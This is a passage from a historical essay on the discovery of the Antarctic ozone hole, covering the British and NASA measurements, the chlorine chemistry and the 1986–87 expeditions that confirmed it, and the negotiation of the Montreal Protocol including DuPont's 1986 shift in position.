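Farman's team had a better argument against the main alternative explanation, a change in the winds that carry ozone to the pole. Weather balloons had shown no apparent change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere. Farman was confident about this, according to a passage from his oral history that a reader posted under Schmidt's article. Shanklin was more cautious. He told Norton that the temperature data were messy and that the Survey had changed its measuring systems, so nobody could be certain whether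 a change came from the air or the equipment.

### Low readings before 1985

NASA scientists had encountered the problem as early as 1978. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where a computer program had failed to calculate ozone from 1970–71 data collected by an earlier satellite, Nimbus-4. One of about eight kinds of failure, a value below a lower limit that he believes was 200 DU, clustered over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed his plots for most of an hour at a team meeting but did not resolve the matter.

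Kleespies now regards the plots as an early sign of ozone destruction. This is doubtful, because October ozone at Halley averaged 300 DU until 1972 and began to decline around 1975. But the team had learnt that its method had problems over Antarctica, six years before this became important.

Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at the Japanese station Syowa from February 1982 to January 1983 and found unusually low values in spring. He presented the results at an ozone conference in Greece in 1984 and published them in a Japanese polar journal that year and in the conference proceedings in 1985. Martin Heimann, in a comment on Schmidt's article, says people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration. Bhartia and McPeters say only that the results did not get much notice.

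Chubachi's evidence was weaker than Halley's. One year of low ozone doesn't establish a trend, and Farman had dismissed the first low Octobers at Halley for much the same reason. Shanklin told Norton that the Japanese record was less continuous than the British one and that Syowa was not as well placed for observing the hole. But Syowa had its own instruments, so comparing its record with Halley's could have resolved much of the doubt about calibration before the end of 1984.

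Shanklin tried to compare his readings with the satellite data. On 10 October 1983 he wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 DU at Halley. He asked whether satellites could confirm them and whether the eruption of El Chichón might be responsible. Harvey Needleman, who headed the balloon branch at Wallops, replied on 29 November that he had forwarded the letter to Alfred Holland, a colleague who worked on ozone. Wallops measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets, while NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland handled the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard.

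As they argue, the letter could not have helped in 1983, because Goddard had not yet processed the October data. But it would have been very useful in the summer of 1984, when the Goddard team was looking for a ground station to check its satellite readings against and knew of only one.

### The satellite data of October 1983

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments. The Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) measured total ozone and its distribution with height, and the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped total ozone over the globe. Within a year, contaminants on the optical surfaces had degraded both instruments. An international panel judged them unsuitable for tracking the small changes that models predicted. Data from the same instruments later led to a separate claim of rapid ozone loss worldwide.

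Goddard found a way to improve the total ozone record in about 1983. But computers were slow and the centre had no digital links for moving the data, so processing ran nearly nine months behind until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say Goddard processed the data for October 1983 in June 1984. Schmidt says this work began in August, and Norton, who had looked into the question, told Shanklin that NASA had identified the hole in July.

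The instruments measured sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back to space. Different arrangements of ozone can produce nearly the same reading, so the program used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. These were built from balloon and other measurements, with total ozone between 200 and 650 DU. The program could not reliably process readings far outside this range, and it flagged them. It flagged many readings over Antarctica for September and October 1983.

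As a temporary solution, the team extended the profiles below 200 DU in a straight line. If P₂₀₀ and P₂₅₀ are the standard profiles for 200 and 250 DU, the profile for a lower total X is

P(X) = P₂₀₀ + [(X − 200)/50] × (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀)

For 150 DU this gives 2 × P₂₀₀ − P₂₅₀. The method assumes that further ozone loss is spread across heights in the same proportions as the loss between 250 and 200 DU. Balloon measurements later showed that these profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but Bhartia and McPeters report that the resulting errors in total ozone were not large.

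The team suspected a fault in the instrument or the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. It then looked for a measurement from the ground. The Red Book had figures from the American station at the South Pole, which had long been a trusted source for checking satellites. These figures were about 300 DU, which looked normal and was roughly twice the satellite values.

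In 1986 the South Pole group reported that the preliminary ground readings for October to December 1983 were invalid because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The British had not sent the Halley data to the Canadian centre, so the Red Book did not include them. Shanklin remembered seeing low Japanese values in the Red Book, which might have given NASA a second check, but he did not say which years they covered.

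In October 1984 the South Pole station sent data directly to Goddard, which confirmed the satellite measurements. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague. At the conference, in August 1985, Bhartia showed a TOMS map of the hole on 1 October 1983. The British paper, published three months before the conference, covered only one station, and the map showed that the loss extended over the whole continent. Another slide compared 3 October 1983 with the same day four years earlier and showed a large fall in ozone over Antarctica, with no visible change at lower latitudes.

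The maps drew much more attention at a meeting in Salzburg later that month. Sherwood Rowland borrowed one from Donald Heath, the scientist in charge of SBUV, and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November 1985. Schmidt believes the article contained the first public use of the word "hole", which Rowland had coined some months before. NASA's first full journal paper on the subject followed in August 1986.

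### Whether NASA's software discarded the hole

NASA's software flagged the low ozone values but did not delete them. Even Farman, who was scathing about NASA's handling of the data, accepted this in his oral history. It contradicts part of the popular story, in which the software threw the values out automatically and nobody at the agency knew about them until Farman's paper made scientists go back and look.

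Accounts differ on whether anyone looked at the flags. Farman said the program was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was told. Shanklin writes that the satellite team had not looked at the data its quality control was rejecting. He also attributes the delay to his unheeded letter and the poor graphics of 1980s computers. Bhartia and McPeters say their team found the problem within hours of processing and analysed it within days. They attribute the months of delay to a lack of good ground data.

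All of these people were recalling events in which their own reputations were at stake, so the December abstract is better evidence than their memories. The team submitted it, under the title *Observation of anomalously small ozone densities in south polar stratosphere during October 1983 and 1984*, five months before the British paper appeared. Farman thought that NASA knew by about January 1985, but the abstract was a month old by then, so the NASA team had clearly found the low values on its own.

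Other differences between the accounts matter less. Schmidt says the program flagged values below 180 DU, while Bhartia and McPeters give 200 DU as the lowest standard profile and say the program flagged data "far outside this range". Both can be true if the program allowed a margin of 20 DU. Schmidt also writes that no observation before 1983 had been below 200 DU. Bhartia and McPeters report values of about 200 DU over Antarctica from 1970 onwards, and Kleespies remembers failures below that limit in the data from 1970–71. Schmidt may have meant only values that scientists had accepted as valid.

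Norton was also puzzled that nobody at NASA noticed the fall in ozone until the summer of 1984, even though earlier Nimbus-7 data showed it. The design of the check may explain this. It flagged single readings below 180 or 200 DU, so a fall from 300 to 210 DU over several years would never trigger it. To notice such a fall, someone has to compare one October with another, as Shanklin did for his open day. Shanklin thought that what people see in data depends largely on how they look at it, and that coming to the backlog with no expectations had helped him.

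Processing delays also held up both groups. Christie's philosophical study *The Ozone Layer* (2001) refers to a "crucial data backlog" in the title of its chapter on the discovery. Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups, and the misdirected letter and unpublished Halley data support his view. The popular story is therefore wrong about the NASA team's ignorance, although a check designed around familiar ozone values did make the hole harder to see, as the story claims.

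Even if Farman's team had not published, NASA would have presented its map in Prague three months later. This makes it hard to believe a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte, quoted by UKRI, that the Montreal Protocol would have been delayed by five to ten years without the three British scientists.

### The assessment then being finished

The British paper appeared as scientists were finishing the international assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. The assessors noted it but did nothing more with it. Tony Cox, who chaired the chemistry chapter, recalled in *Interview of Tony Cox* (Brysse, 2009) that the final version contained a few hints that the polar regions might be different, but nothing to suggest a disturbance this large.

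Cox admitted that he had strongly shared the view that surface reactions had only a small effect. Gas-phase chemistry seemed to explain most of what scientists observed, and he saw no reason to complicate the subject further. He also thought people had believed they had more time because nobody had yet measured a clear loss of ozone.

The assessors had good reason to be careful about the Halley paper. In May 1985 it was the only widely known report of the loss, it came from a single station, and its explanation was speculative. Nobody had yet shown the satellite map in public. But the assessors' doubts about the explanation did not apply to the measurements, which Farman's team had checked against two instruments and for several possible errors. Without taking a position on the cause, they could have told governments that well-tested measurements from one station showed a loss thirty times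 faster than the expected global rate. They could also have asked NASA and the Japanese for their Antarctic data.

Farman had the impression that nobody who knew anything about ozone had read his paper. He heard very little until the US embassy called to say that Robert Watson of NASA was coming over with satellite maps, and asked whether he would like to see them.

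## Finding the cause: rival theories and the Antarctic expeditions of 1986 and 1987

Farman's paper and the satellite maps showed that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring, but not why. By the end of 1986 theorists had proposed three kinds of explanation: rising air, nitrogen compounds produced by an active sun, and chlorine from CFCs. But they had very few Antarctic measurements to test these theories. American-led expeditions collected the missing data, on the ground in 1986 and mainly from aircraft in 1987, and found that chlorine was responsible.

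### Rising air, solar activity or chlorine

Air normally sinks over Antarctica in winter and spring, bringing ozone down from higher up. In 1986 Ka-Kit Tung and colleagues, and separately Jerry Mahlman and Stephen Fels, suggested that the returning sun might be warming the very cold lower stratosphere enough to make the air rise instead. On this view, ozone-poor air from the troposphere had risen and replaced ozone-rich air, and nothing had destroyed the ozone.

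There was some evidence that a change in the weather had caused the hole. The mission plan for the 1987 flights, excerpted in the *Science Introduction* from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reports that October ozone at Halley from 1957 to 1985 correlated strongly (−0.74) with the temperature of the southern oceans in the preceding months. But two quantities that both drift over thirty years can easily correlate without a causal link, and the planners could see no mechanism. They also noted that the wind changes scientists had found in the upper stratosphere could affect only the ozone above about 30 km, which is 15–20% of the total, whereas 40–50% had been lost.

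The satellite maps offered better support. They showed a ring of high ozone around the hole, at about 55–60° south. During September ozone rose in the ring while it fell over the pole, so the average south of 45° hardly changed, as if the winds were only moving ozone around. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the Ozone Trends Panel's report by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, explains why scientists disputed this argument. Nobody knew how much ozone was flowing in from farther north, and in 1987 the average did fall. Over the nine years to 1987, the average south of 44° also dropped by 40 to 50 DU, which movement within the region can't explain.

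Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan proposed that solar activity had caused the ozone loss. It had been high in the early 1980s, and it produces nitrogen oxides far above the stratosphere. If these sank over Antarctica in winter, they could destroy ozone through the catalytic cycle that Crutzen had described. The loss would then be natural and temporary, since solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years.

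Several groups argued that chlorine was the cause. Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Sherwood Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that polar stratospheric clouds were releasing it from its reservoir compounds, and Michael McElroy's group at Harvard stressed its reactions with bromine. The chemists disagreed about the details, but all their theories required far more chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the lower stratosphere than gas-phase reactions could supply. The chemical and dynamical camps also overlapped. Tung's paper on whether the cause was dynamics or chemistry developed both the bromine idea and the one about rising air.

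The explanations had different consequences for gases that scientists could measure:

| | Rising air | Solar nitrogen oxides | Chlorine released on clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | low where air has risen from below | largest loss high up, with recovery as the sun quietens | loss at cloud height, about 12–25 km, after sunlight returns |
| Nitrogen oxides | no increase needed | high | low |
| Chlorine monoxide | no increase | no increase | about 100 times the usual amount |
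| Nitrous oxide (N₂O) | high | low | low |

Nitrous oxide was a useful tracer of air movement because it comes from the ground and breaks down in the middle and upper stratosphere. Air that has recently risen therefore contains more of it than air that has sunk. The two chemical theories differed on nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). The solar theory required more of it, while the chlorine theory required less, because NO₂ turns ClO back into chlorine nitrate.

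There was evidence against the solar theory before anyone went to Antarctica to test it. In 1978 John Noxon published measurements showing that NO₂ drops steeply towards the poles, a feature that became known as the Noxon cliff. The 1985 assessment listed it among the unsolved problems of stratospheric chemistry. Solomon thinks scientists might arguably have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood the cliff in the early 1980s.

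### From winter darkness to free chlorine

The accepted mechanism starts with the polar night. The sun sets at the South Pole in late March, and the stratosphere there cools by radiating heat to space. Farther north, ozone still absorbs sunlight and keeps the air warmer. The resulting pressure difference pushes air towards the pole, and the Earth's rotation turns it to the left, creating a ring of westerly wind that blows at more than 50 metres a second. Air inside this ring, called the polar vortex, hardly mixes with warmer air from middle latitudes. It sinks during the winter, bringing down chlorine that ultraviolet light has split from CFCs higher up. Nearly all of this chlorine is in two reservoir compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂).

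According to Douglass and colleagues, the temperature at 20 km stays below −80°C from mid-May to mid-October. The stratosphere contains only about five parts per million of water vapour, so clouds form only in such cold. In 1986 two groups, Toon's and that of Crutzen and Arnold, pointed out that nitric acid and water can freeze together as nitric acid trihydrate at temperatures several degrees too warm for ice. Clouds could then be more common than chemists had assumed. Measurements in 1987 confirmed that the cloud particles contain nitric acid, although later work found that some are liquid droplets.

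On the particles, the reservoirs react as follows:

- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃
- ClONO₂ + H₂O → HOCl + HNO₃
- HCl + HOCl → Cl₂ + H₂O

The last two reactions add up to the first, and laboratory work later showed that part of the chlorine takes this two-step route. Either way, the chlorine leaves the particle as Cl₂, while the nitrogen stays behind as nitric acid (HNO₃). Chemists had judged these surface reactions unimportant before 1985.

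Locking up the nitrogen matters as much as releasing the chlorine. If NO₂ were plentiful, the reaction

ClO + NO₂ + M → ClONO₂ + M

would soon put the chlorine back into its reservoir. The clouds prevent this by turning nitrogen oxides into nitric acid, partly through a further reaction, N₂O₅ + H₂O → 2 HNO₃. Large particles then fall out of the stratosphere and take the nitrogen with them, so it doesn't return when the clouds evaporate.

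Ozone loss still has to wait for the sun. Visible light is enough to split the chlorine molecule:

Cl₂ + light → 2 Cl

This explains why the hole appears in spring. In midwinter the air is cold enough for the clouds but mostly dark, and in summer it is sunlit but too warm for them. A little ozone disappears in winter, when waves in the atmosphere briefly carry polar air out into sunlight.

### The dimer cycle

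Free chlorine alone could not explain the hole, because the cycle proposed in 1974 needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce throughout the lower stratosphere. They are even scarcer over Antarctica in early spring, when the sun is near the horizon and very little of the ultraviolet light that splits them from ozone gets through. Each chlorine atom would therefore destroy one ozone molecule and then remain as ClO.

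Solomon and her co-authors had first suggested a cycle in which ClO reacts with the hydrogen compound HO₂ instead. This turned out to be too slow to destroy enough ozone so early in spring. They were right about the clouds, but the main cycle came from Luisa and Mario Molina in 1987. It depends on two ClO molecules joining to form a dimer, Cl₂O₂:

1. ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M
2. Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO
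3. ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M
4. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)

The net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, with both ClO molecules restored. No step needs a free oxygen atom, and visible light can split the dimer, so the cycle runs even under a low sun. The density of the air makes oxygen atoms scarce but speeds up step 1, because that step needs a third molecule. The cold also helps, because in warmer air the dimer tends to fall apart into two ClO molecules before light splits it, and then no ozone is lost.

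The cycle of 1974 and the dimer cycle respond very differently to extra chlorine. Let C be the concentration of ClO, A that of oxygen atoms and M that of air, with k₁ and k₂ as rate constants that chemists measure in the laboratory. The rates of ozone loss are then approximately

1974 cycle: loss = 2 × k₁ × A × C

dimer cycle: loss = 2 × k₂ × M × C²

The dimer cycle's rate depends on the square of the ClO concentration because two ClO molecules have to collide. Doubling the ClO doubles both the number of molecules and how often each one collides with another, so the reaction runs four times as fast. Gas-phase theory gave about 10 parts per trillion (ppt) of ClO at 20 km. Raising this to 1,000 ppt, as the clouds do, makes the 1974 cycle 100 times faster but the dimer cycle 10,000 times faster. The dimer cycle, which is negligible at normal ClO levels, then becomes the main cause of ozone loss.

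The dimer equation also helps explain why the loss is so complete. It contains no term for ozone because step 1, which sets the overall rate, does not involve ozone. The amount lost each day therefore stays about the same until very little is left. Douglass and colleagues put the loss at about 1–2% a day from late August, and report that nearly all the ozone between 16 and 20 km has gone by early October. If the daily loss were instead 2% of the remaining ozone, almost half would still be there after 40 days.

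Bromine speeds things up. It comes from halons (used in fire extinguishers) and methyl bromide, and reacts with ClO in a related cycle:

1. BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂
2. Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂
3. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Again the net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, without any free oxygen atoms. The stratosphere contains about 1/200 as much bromine as chlorine, but bromine's reservoirs hold it weakly, so most of it stays active. Solomon attributes about 75% of the loss in the ozone hole to the dimer cycle and about 20% to the bromine cycle. BrO and ClO can also react to form chlorine dioxide (OClO). This reaction destroys no ozone, but it gave scientists on the ground another gas to look for.

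The hole closes as the sun warms the vortex in late spring. The clouds disappear, chlorine returns to its reservoirs, and the vortex breaks up and lets in ozone-rich air from farther north.

### McMurdo Station, 1986

The National Science Foundation organised the first National Ozone Expedition, which went to McMurdo Station, the American base at 78° south, from August to November 1986. According to Solomon's *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986*, eighteen scientists from four institutions took part, and each group used its own method.

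The University of Wyoming used 33 balloons to measure ozone at different heights. The loss developed rapidly in September and was confined to heights between about 10 and 22 km, well below the 40 km where gas-phase chemistry would have its main effect. The solar theory also implied greater losses higher up. Some balloons also measured particles, and the Wyoming group concluded from these measurements that air movements were probably not the cause.

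Robert de Zafra, Philip Solomon and their colleagues from the State University of New York at Stony Brook used a spectrometer to detect faint radio emissions, at 260 to 280 gigahertz, from molecules overhead. Near 20 km they found roughly 100 times the usual amount of ClO. The ClO level rose by day and fell at night, as it should if the chlorine theory was right. With the same instrument they found very little nitrous oxide, which meant that the air had been sinking.

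Susan Solomon's group from NOAA identified gases by the wavelengths they absorbed from visible light reaching the ground. They found about 50 times the expected amount of OClO and very little NO₂. Crofton Farmer's team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used infrared light to compare hydrogen chloride with hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride is almost completely inert, so its amount changes only as the air moves. The ratio of the two gases therefore showed that chemical reactions were removing hydrogen chloride.

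In October the team briefed reporters in Washington by satellite. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported "strong evidence" that the cause was chemical rather than winds or solar activity. *Scientists seek cause of ozone hole* (1986), an account of the briefing in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, was more cautious and said the scientists had strong evidence against two of the theories and "suspected" a chemical process. Solomon was similarly cautious in her written report. She wrote that chlorine chemistry "probably" played an important role and that the issue was "far from being fully resolved".

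Her caution was reasonable. The Stony Brook instrument could measure how ClO varied with height only above about 20 km, while the greatest ozone loss was at 14–18 km. ClO was clearly present lower down, but the group could not tell how much there was at each level. All the measurements came from one site, and nobody had yet measured ClO and ozone in the same parcel of air. The expedition had also arrived too late to observe the air before the chlorine changes began.

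Groups returned to Antarctica in 1987 for a second National Ozone Expedition, which NOAA's *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole* describes. That September the Stony Brook group again measured ClO from McMurdo, and the amounts agreed with those an aircraft was recording inside the vortex.

### The flights from Punta Arenas, 1987

The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment was a much larger operation. Zurer (1987) reports in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* that 160 scientists, engineers and technicians took over nearly all of the 108 hotel rooms in Punta Arenas, a Chilean city at 53° south. NASA led the campaign with partners that included NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

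NASA sent two aircraft. The ER-2, a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane, could fly into the ozone hole at altitudes up to about 21 km. Its 14 instruments measured ozone, ClO, BrO, nitrogen compounds, water, nitrous oxide and cloud particles directly in the air. The DC-8 flew below the hole and used a laser to map ozone and particles above the aircraft. Its other instruments measured gases such as hydrogen chloride, nitric acid and OClO. Adrian Tuck, a NOAA scientist on the mission, recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017) that the ER-2 first flew south on 17 August, with instruments chosen to test the competing theories. By the end of September, the ER-2 had made 12 flights and the DC-8 had made 13.

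On a typical flight, the ER-2 flew at an altitude of about 18 km to 72° south, dropped to about 13 km, then climbed again and returned. James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard had built its ClO instrument. Nitric oxide added to the incoming air turned ClO into chlorine atoms, a lamp made the atoms fluoresce, and their brightness showed how much ClO was present. *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, a summary of the flights, gives about 10 ppt near 55° south and 50 ppt at 60°. ClO rose steeply farther south, inside the vortex, and reached about 1,000 ppt by mid-September. The highest value was about 1,300 ppt.

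Accounts differ on how unusual the ClO level was. Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, says it was 500 times higher than at middle latitudes, while Solomon says it was about 100 times what gas-phase theory predicted. The lower figure seems better supported. Zurer also reports that the Harvard team measured 55 ppt in the Arctic in February 1988, five times its reading at 35° north. That makes the mid-latitude value about 11 ppt, less than a hundredth of the Antarctic maximum.

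Two flights showed how ClO and ozone were related. On 23 August, ClO rose sharply south of 65° while ozone stayed roughly level. On 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, ClO was again high inside the vortex, but ozone there had fallen steeply. Anderson told Zurer that in the roughly three weeks between the flights, ozone had dropped "precisely within the region defined by high chlorine monoxide". NOAA's *Research Overview* describes this inverse correlation as among the most compelling evidence from the mission.

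The 1987 hole was the deepest up to then. Ozone over central Antarctica fell from 320 DU in mid-August to 120 DU on 5 October, according to the National Academies, and Hartmann and colleagues report losses of 95% at some heights between 15 and 20 km. The sun had been near the minimum of its cycle in 1986, so such a deep hole was hard to reconcile with a solar cause.

### What the correlation proved

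The 16 September flight alone could have been interpreted another way. Air inside the vortex differs from the air outside in temperature, origin and other respects, so it could have had low ozone and high ClO for unrelated reasons. The August flight makes this unlikely, because it found the ClO boundary before ozone had fallen inside it. It is also hard to see how low ozone could have caused the high ClO, since chlorine atoms need ozone to form ClO. A lack of ozone should, if anything, reduce ClO.

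Measurements from the other instruments were evidence against the rival theories. Nitrous oxide was low, which again meant that air was sinking, and nitric oxide was low where the solar theory predicted it would be high. Both water vapour and total reactive nitrogen dropped sharply where ClO rose, as they would if cloud particles had fallen out of the air. The stratosphere also had not cooled much in winter, before the ozone loss began each September. The colder springs that some meteorologists had noticed resulted mainly from the hole, since air with less ozone absorbs less sunlight.

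The meteorologists were right that the weather matters. Without the vortex and its extreme cold there would be no hole, and changes in the weather make it deeper in some years than others. Hartmann and colleagues reported that the satellite average for October at about 80° south was 192 DU in 1985, 212 DU in 1986 and 157 DU in 1987. A steady increase in chlorine can't explain the partial recovery in 1986.

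A correlation could not show that the chlorine was destroying ozone fast enough to make the hole. To show that, chemists had to measure in the laboratory how quickly ClO forms the dimer in cold air, how quickly light splits the dimer, and which products result. If light turned the dimer back into two ClO molecules, the cycle would destroy no ozone. These answers stayed uncertain for a while after the Molinas' proposal, but laboratory studies, including one published in 1989, confirmed that the cycle was important. According to Solomon, combining the laboratory rates with the amounts measured over Antarctica, 1,000–1,300 ppt of ClO and 7–10 ppt of BrO, shows ozone near 20 km falling by 0.06–0.1 parts per million a day and almost gone in 40 to 60 days. This is roughly the speed at which the hole forms.

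Showing that the chlorine came from CFCs also took separate evidence, because ClO from a volcano would destroy ozone just as well. Rain and snow wash out nearly all the hydrogen chloride from volcanoes and sea salt before it reaches the stratosphere. Measurements in 1992 found about 3 parts per billion of chlorine from CFCs and related industrial gases in the air entering the stratosphere. Methyl chloride, the only chlorine compound there with large natural sources, supplied 0.5–0.6 parts per billion. Satellite measurements later showed hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride increasing together near 50 km, in amounts that matched the CFCs measured at the ground. Solomon concludes that human activity accounted for about 85% of the chlorine in the stratosphere in 1992.

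### From preliminary findings to publication

The campaign's organisers released their first results on 30 September 1987, a day after the last Antarctic flight. In their end-of-mission statement, catalogued as *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), the scientists said they would normally take months or years to disclose findings on such a complex question, but were making an exception because the public had good reason to be concerned. They called the findings preliminary and said that peer review would follow and that the views were their own, not necessarily those of the sponsors. Dan Albritton of NOAA described the cause as an "exquisite interplay between meteorology and chemistry", according to the Los Angeles Times.

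Scientists first presented the full results publicly in May 1988, at a week-long meeting in Snowmass, Colorado. Zurer reports that the debate over whether chemistry or air movement caused the hole was over by then. Scientists who had insisted a year earlier that natural changes in the atmosphere could explain at least part of the hole had accepted that chlorine was responsible. Researchers still disagreed about how well the vortex holds its air. Tuck thought air might pass through it and spread the ozone loss to other latitudes, while others thought very little leaked out.

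Zurer adds that, in retrospect, the first ground expedition had already supplied all the key data in 1986. Its findings of high ClO, low NO₂ and sinking air were enough to reject the rival theories. But only the aircraft measurements showed ozone falling over several weeks in the same air that contained the chlorine, and this seems to be what persuaded many sceptics. Most of the detailed papers appeared in two special issues of the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which NOAA's *Publications* dates to 30 August and 30 November 1989, about two years after the flights.

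## The Montreal Protocol of 1987, agreed before the cause was settled

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the scientists in Punta Arenas released their first aircraft results. The official case for cutting CFCs rested on gas-phase models and did not depend on Antarctica. In 1984 the same kind of model had forecast an ozone loss of only 2–4%, but the forecasts were now much larger because CFC use had started to grow again.

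### Rising CFC use and larger forecasts

World production of CFCs fell after some governments restricted aerosol sprays, and it stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. It then grew by about 5% a year as sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam replaced the lost aerosol sales. The EPA had discussed a production freeze in 1980 but felt less urgency as forecasts of ozone loss fell. In January 1986 it published a new plan for workshops, a risk assessment and possible rules. It explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal, when it proposed regulations to carry out the Protocol.

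The agency used a simplified one-dimensional model to forecast the loss of total ozone at three rates of growth in CFC use, assuming no new controls:

| Year | Low growth (about 1.2% a year) | Middle growth (about 2.7%) | High growth (about 3.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2030 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 2050 | 4.3% | 12.3% | over 50% |
| 2075 | 7.0% | 39.9% | over 50% |

The three forecasts are almost the same for 2000, so early ozone measurements could not have shown which one the world was following. At the agency's yearly growth rates, CFC use in 2050 is about 2.6 times its starting level in the low case and 5.8 times in the middle case. The middle case therefore has a little over twice the low case's CFC use, but it has nearly six times the ozone loss in 2075. A likely reason is that chlorine increases beyond the amount that the available nitrogen can hold in chlorine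 nitrate.

This model gave only a global average, so it could not have shown an ozone hole. The EPA admitted that even the full models did not predict the Antarctic loss, but considered them the best tools available. They were good enough to show that emissions should not be allowed to grow just because the losses forecast under steady emissions were small.

US law allowed regulation without proof of damage. A 1977 addition to the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate anything it could "reasonably" expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued to make the EPA use this power. A settlement, later extended, gave the agency until 1 December 1987 to propose rules or explain why it would not. American producers therefore faced possible national controls whether or not other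 countries agreed to a treaty.

### DuPont's change of position in 1986

DuPont, an American chemical company, had the most at stake of any producer, with more than half of US CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It had argued for years that further regulation should wait for better science, but in September 1986 it announced that it would support a worldwide limit on emissions.

DuPont explained the change in a position statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its CFC business. The company had favored waiting because it believed that ozone loss would be slow and that research would settle the main questions fairly soon. It still believed that the loss would be slow, and said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But twelve years of research had convinced it that the remaining uncertainties "could take decades" to resolve. All the models now predicted significant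 ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. Because nobody could say what rate of growth was safe, DuPont now supported setting a limit.

The statement does not mention the ozone hole, and it cites measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. When the journal *Environmental Conservation* reprinted it, the editor added a footnote directing readers to a comment by Rowland and to a statement from the National Ozone Expedition.

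The announcement was based on a study that two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, had begun in June 1986. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), Steed and McFarland combined the company's figures on rising production with models like those in the 1985 international assessment. Nearly every scenario they tried produced a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

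Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont also acted out of commercial interest. Steed and the director of the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, believed strict US rules were inevitable unless industry moved first. DuPont was wary of unilateral rules because US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the American aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. An international limit would at least bind DuPont's competitors too.

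A limit could also create a market for substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals, and their real price had barely moved in over ten years. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies could make them. Buyers would not pay this while CFCs were freely available. But the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner, so manufacturers could absorb the higher price if they had no choice. DuPont said, more cautiously, that it could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if the market or regulators supplied the "necessary incentives".

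Pielke gives more weight to the technology, writing that DuPont had identified one substitute, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way of making it by 1980. That does not mean a replacement was ready for sale, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe the company stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded. Pielke also says DuPont was interested in alternatives because its original CFC patents were about to expire. This is hard to believe, because the chemicals dated from the 1920s and US patents then lasted 17 years. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

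It is hard to say which motive mattered most, because a worldwide limit served them all. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, so the modelling explains better than the price of CFCs does why DuPont moved in 1986, after production had started to rise. But DuPont would probably have been less willing to act on its scientists' advice if it had expected to lose money.

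DuPont conceded less than its later reputation suggests. It supported a limit on growth but continued to say in public that the science did not justify immediate cuts. The EPA wanted to phase CFCs out within about ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. DuPont's admission that industry could produce substitutes in about five years was probably the most useful part of its statement for the negotiators. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted limits, but only ones that left room for some growth.

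DuPont announced a complete phase-out in 1988, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported.

### The negotiations and the dispute in Washington

Talks resumed on 1 December 1986. At this first session most delegations agreed that emissions needed some international control, according to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper, UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987). They disagreed about which chemicals to control, how strictly and how soon, and how to divide the limits among countries. The United States led the call for a scheduled phase-down. Further sessions followed in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva in April.

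The American delegation wanted an eventual cut of 95%, while the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed going beyond a first cut of 20%. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), a study based on more than 35 interviews, reports that a small committee of past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council first prepared the European position. The committee could support stricter controls once Britain had rotated off it, though Britain could still block them in the full group.

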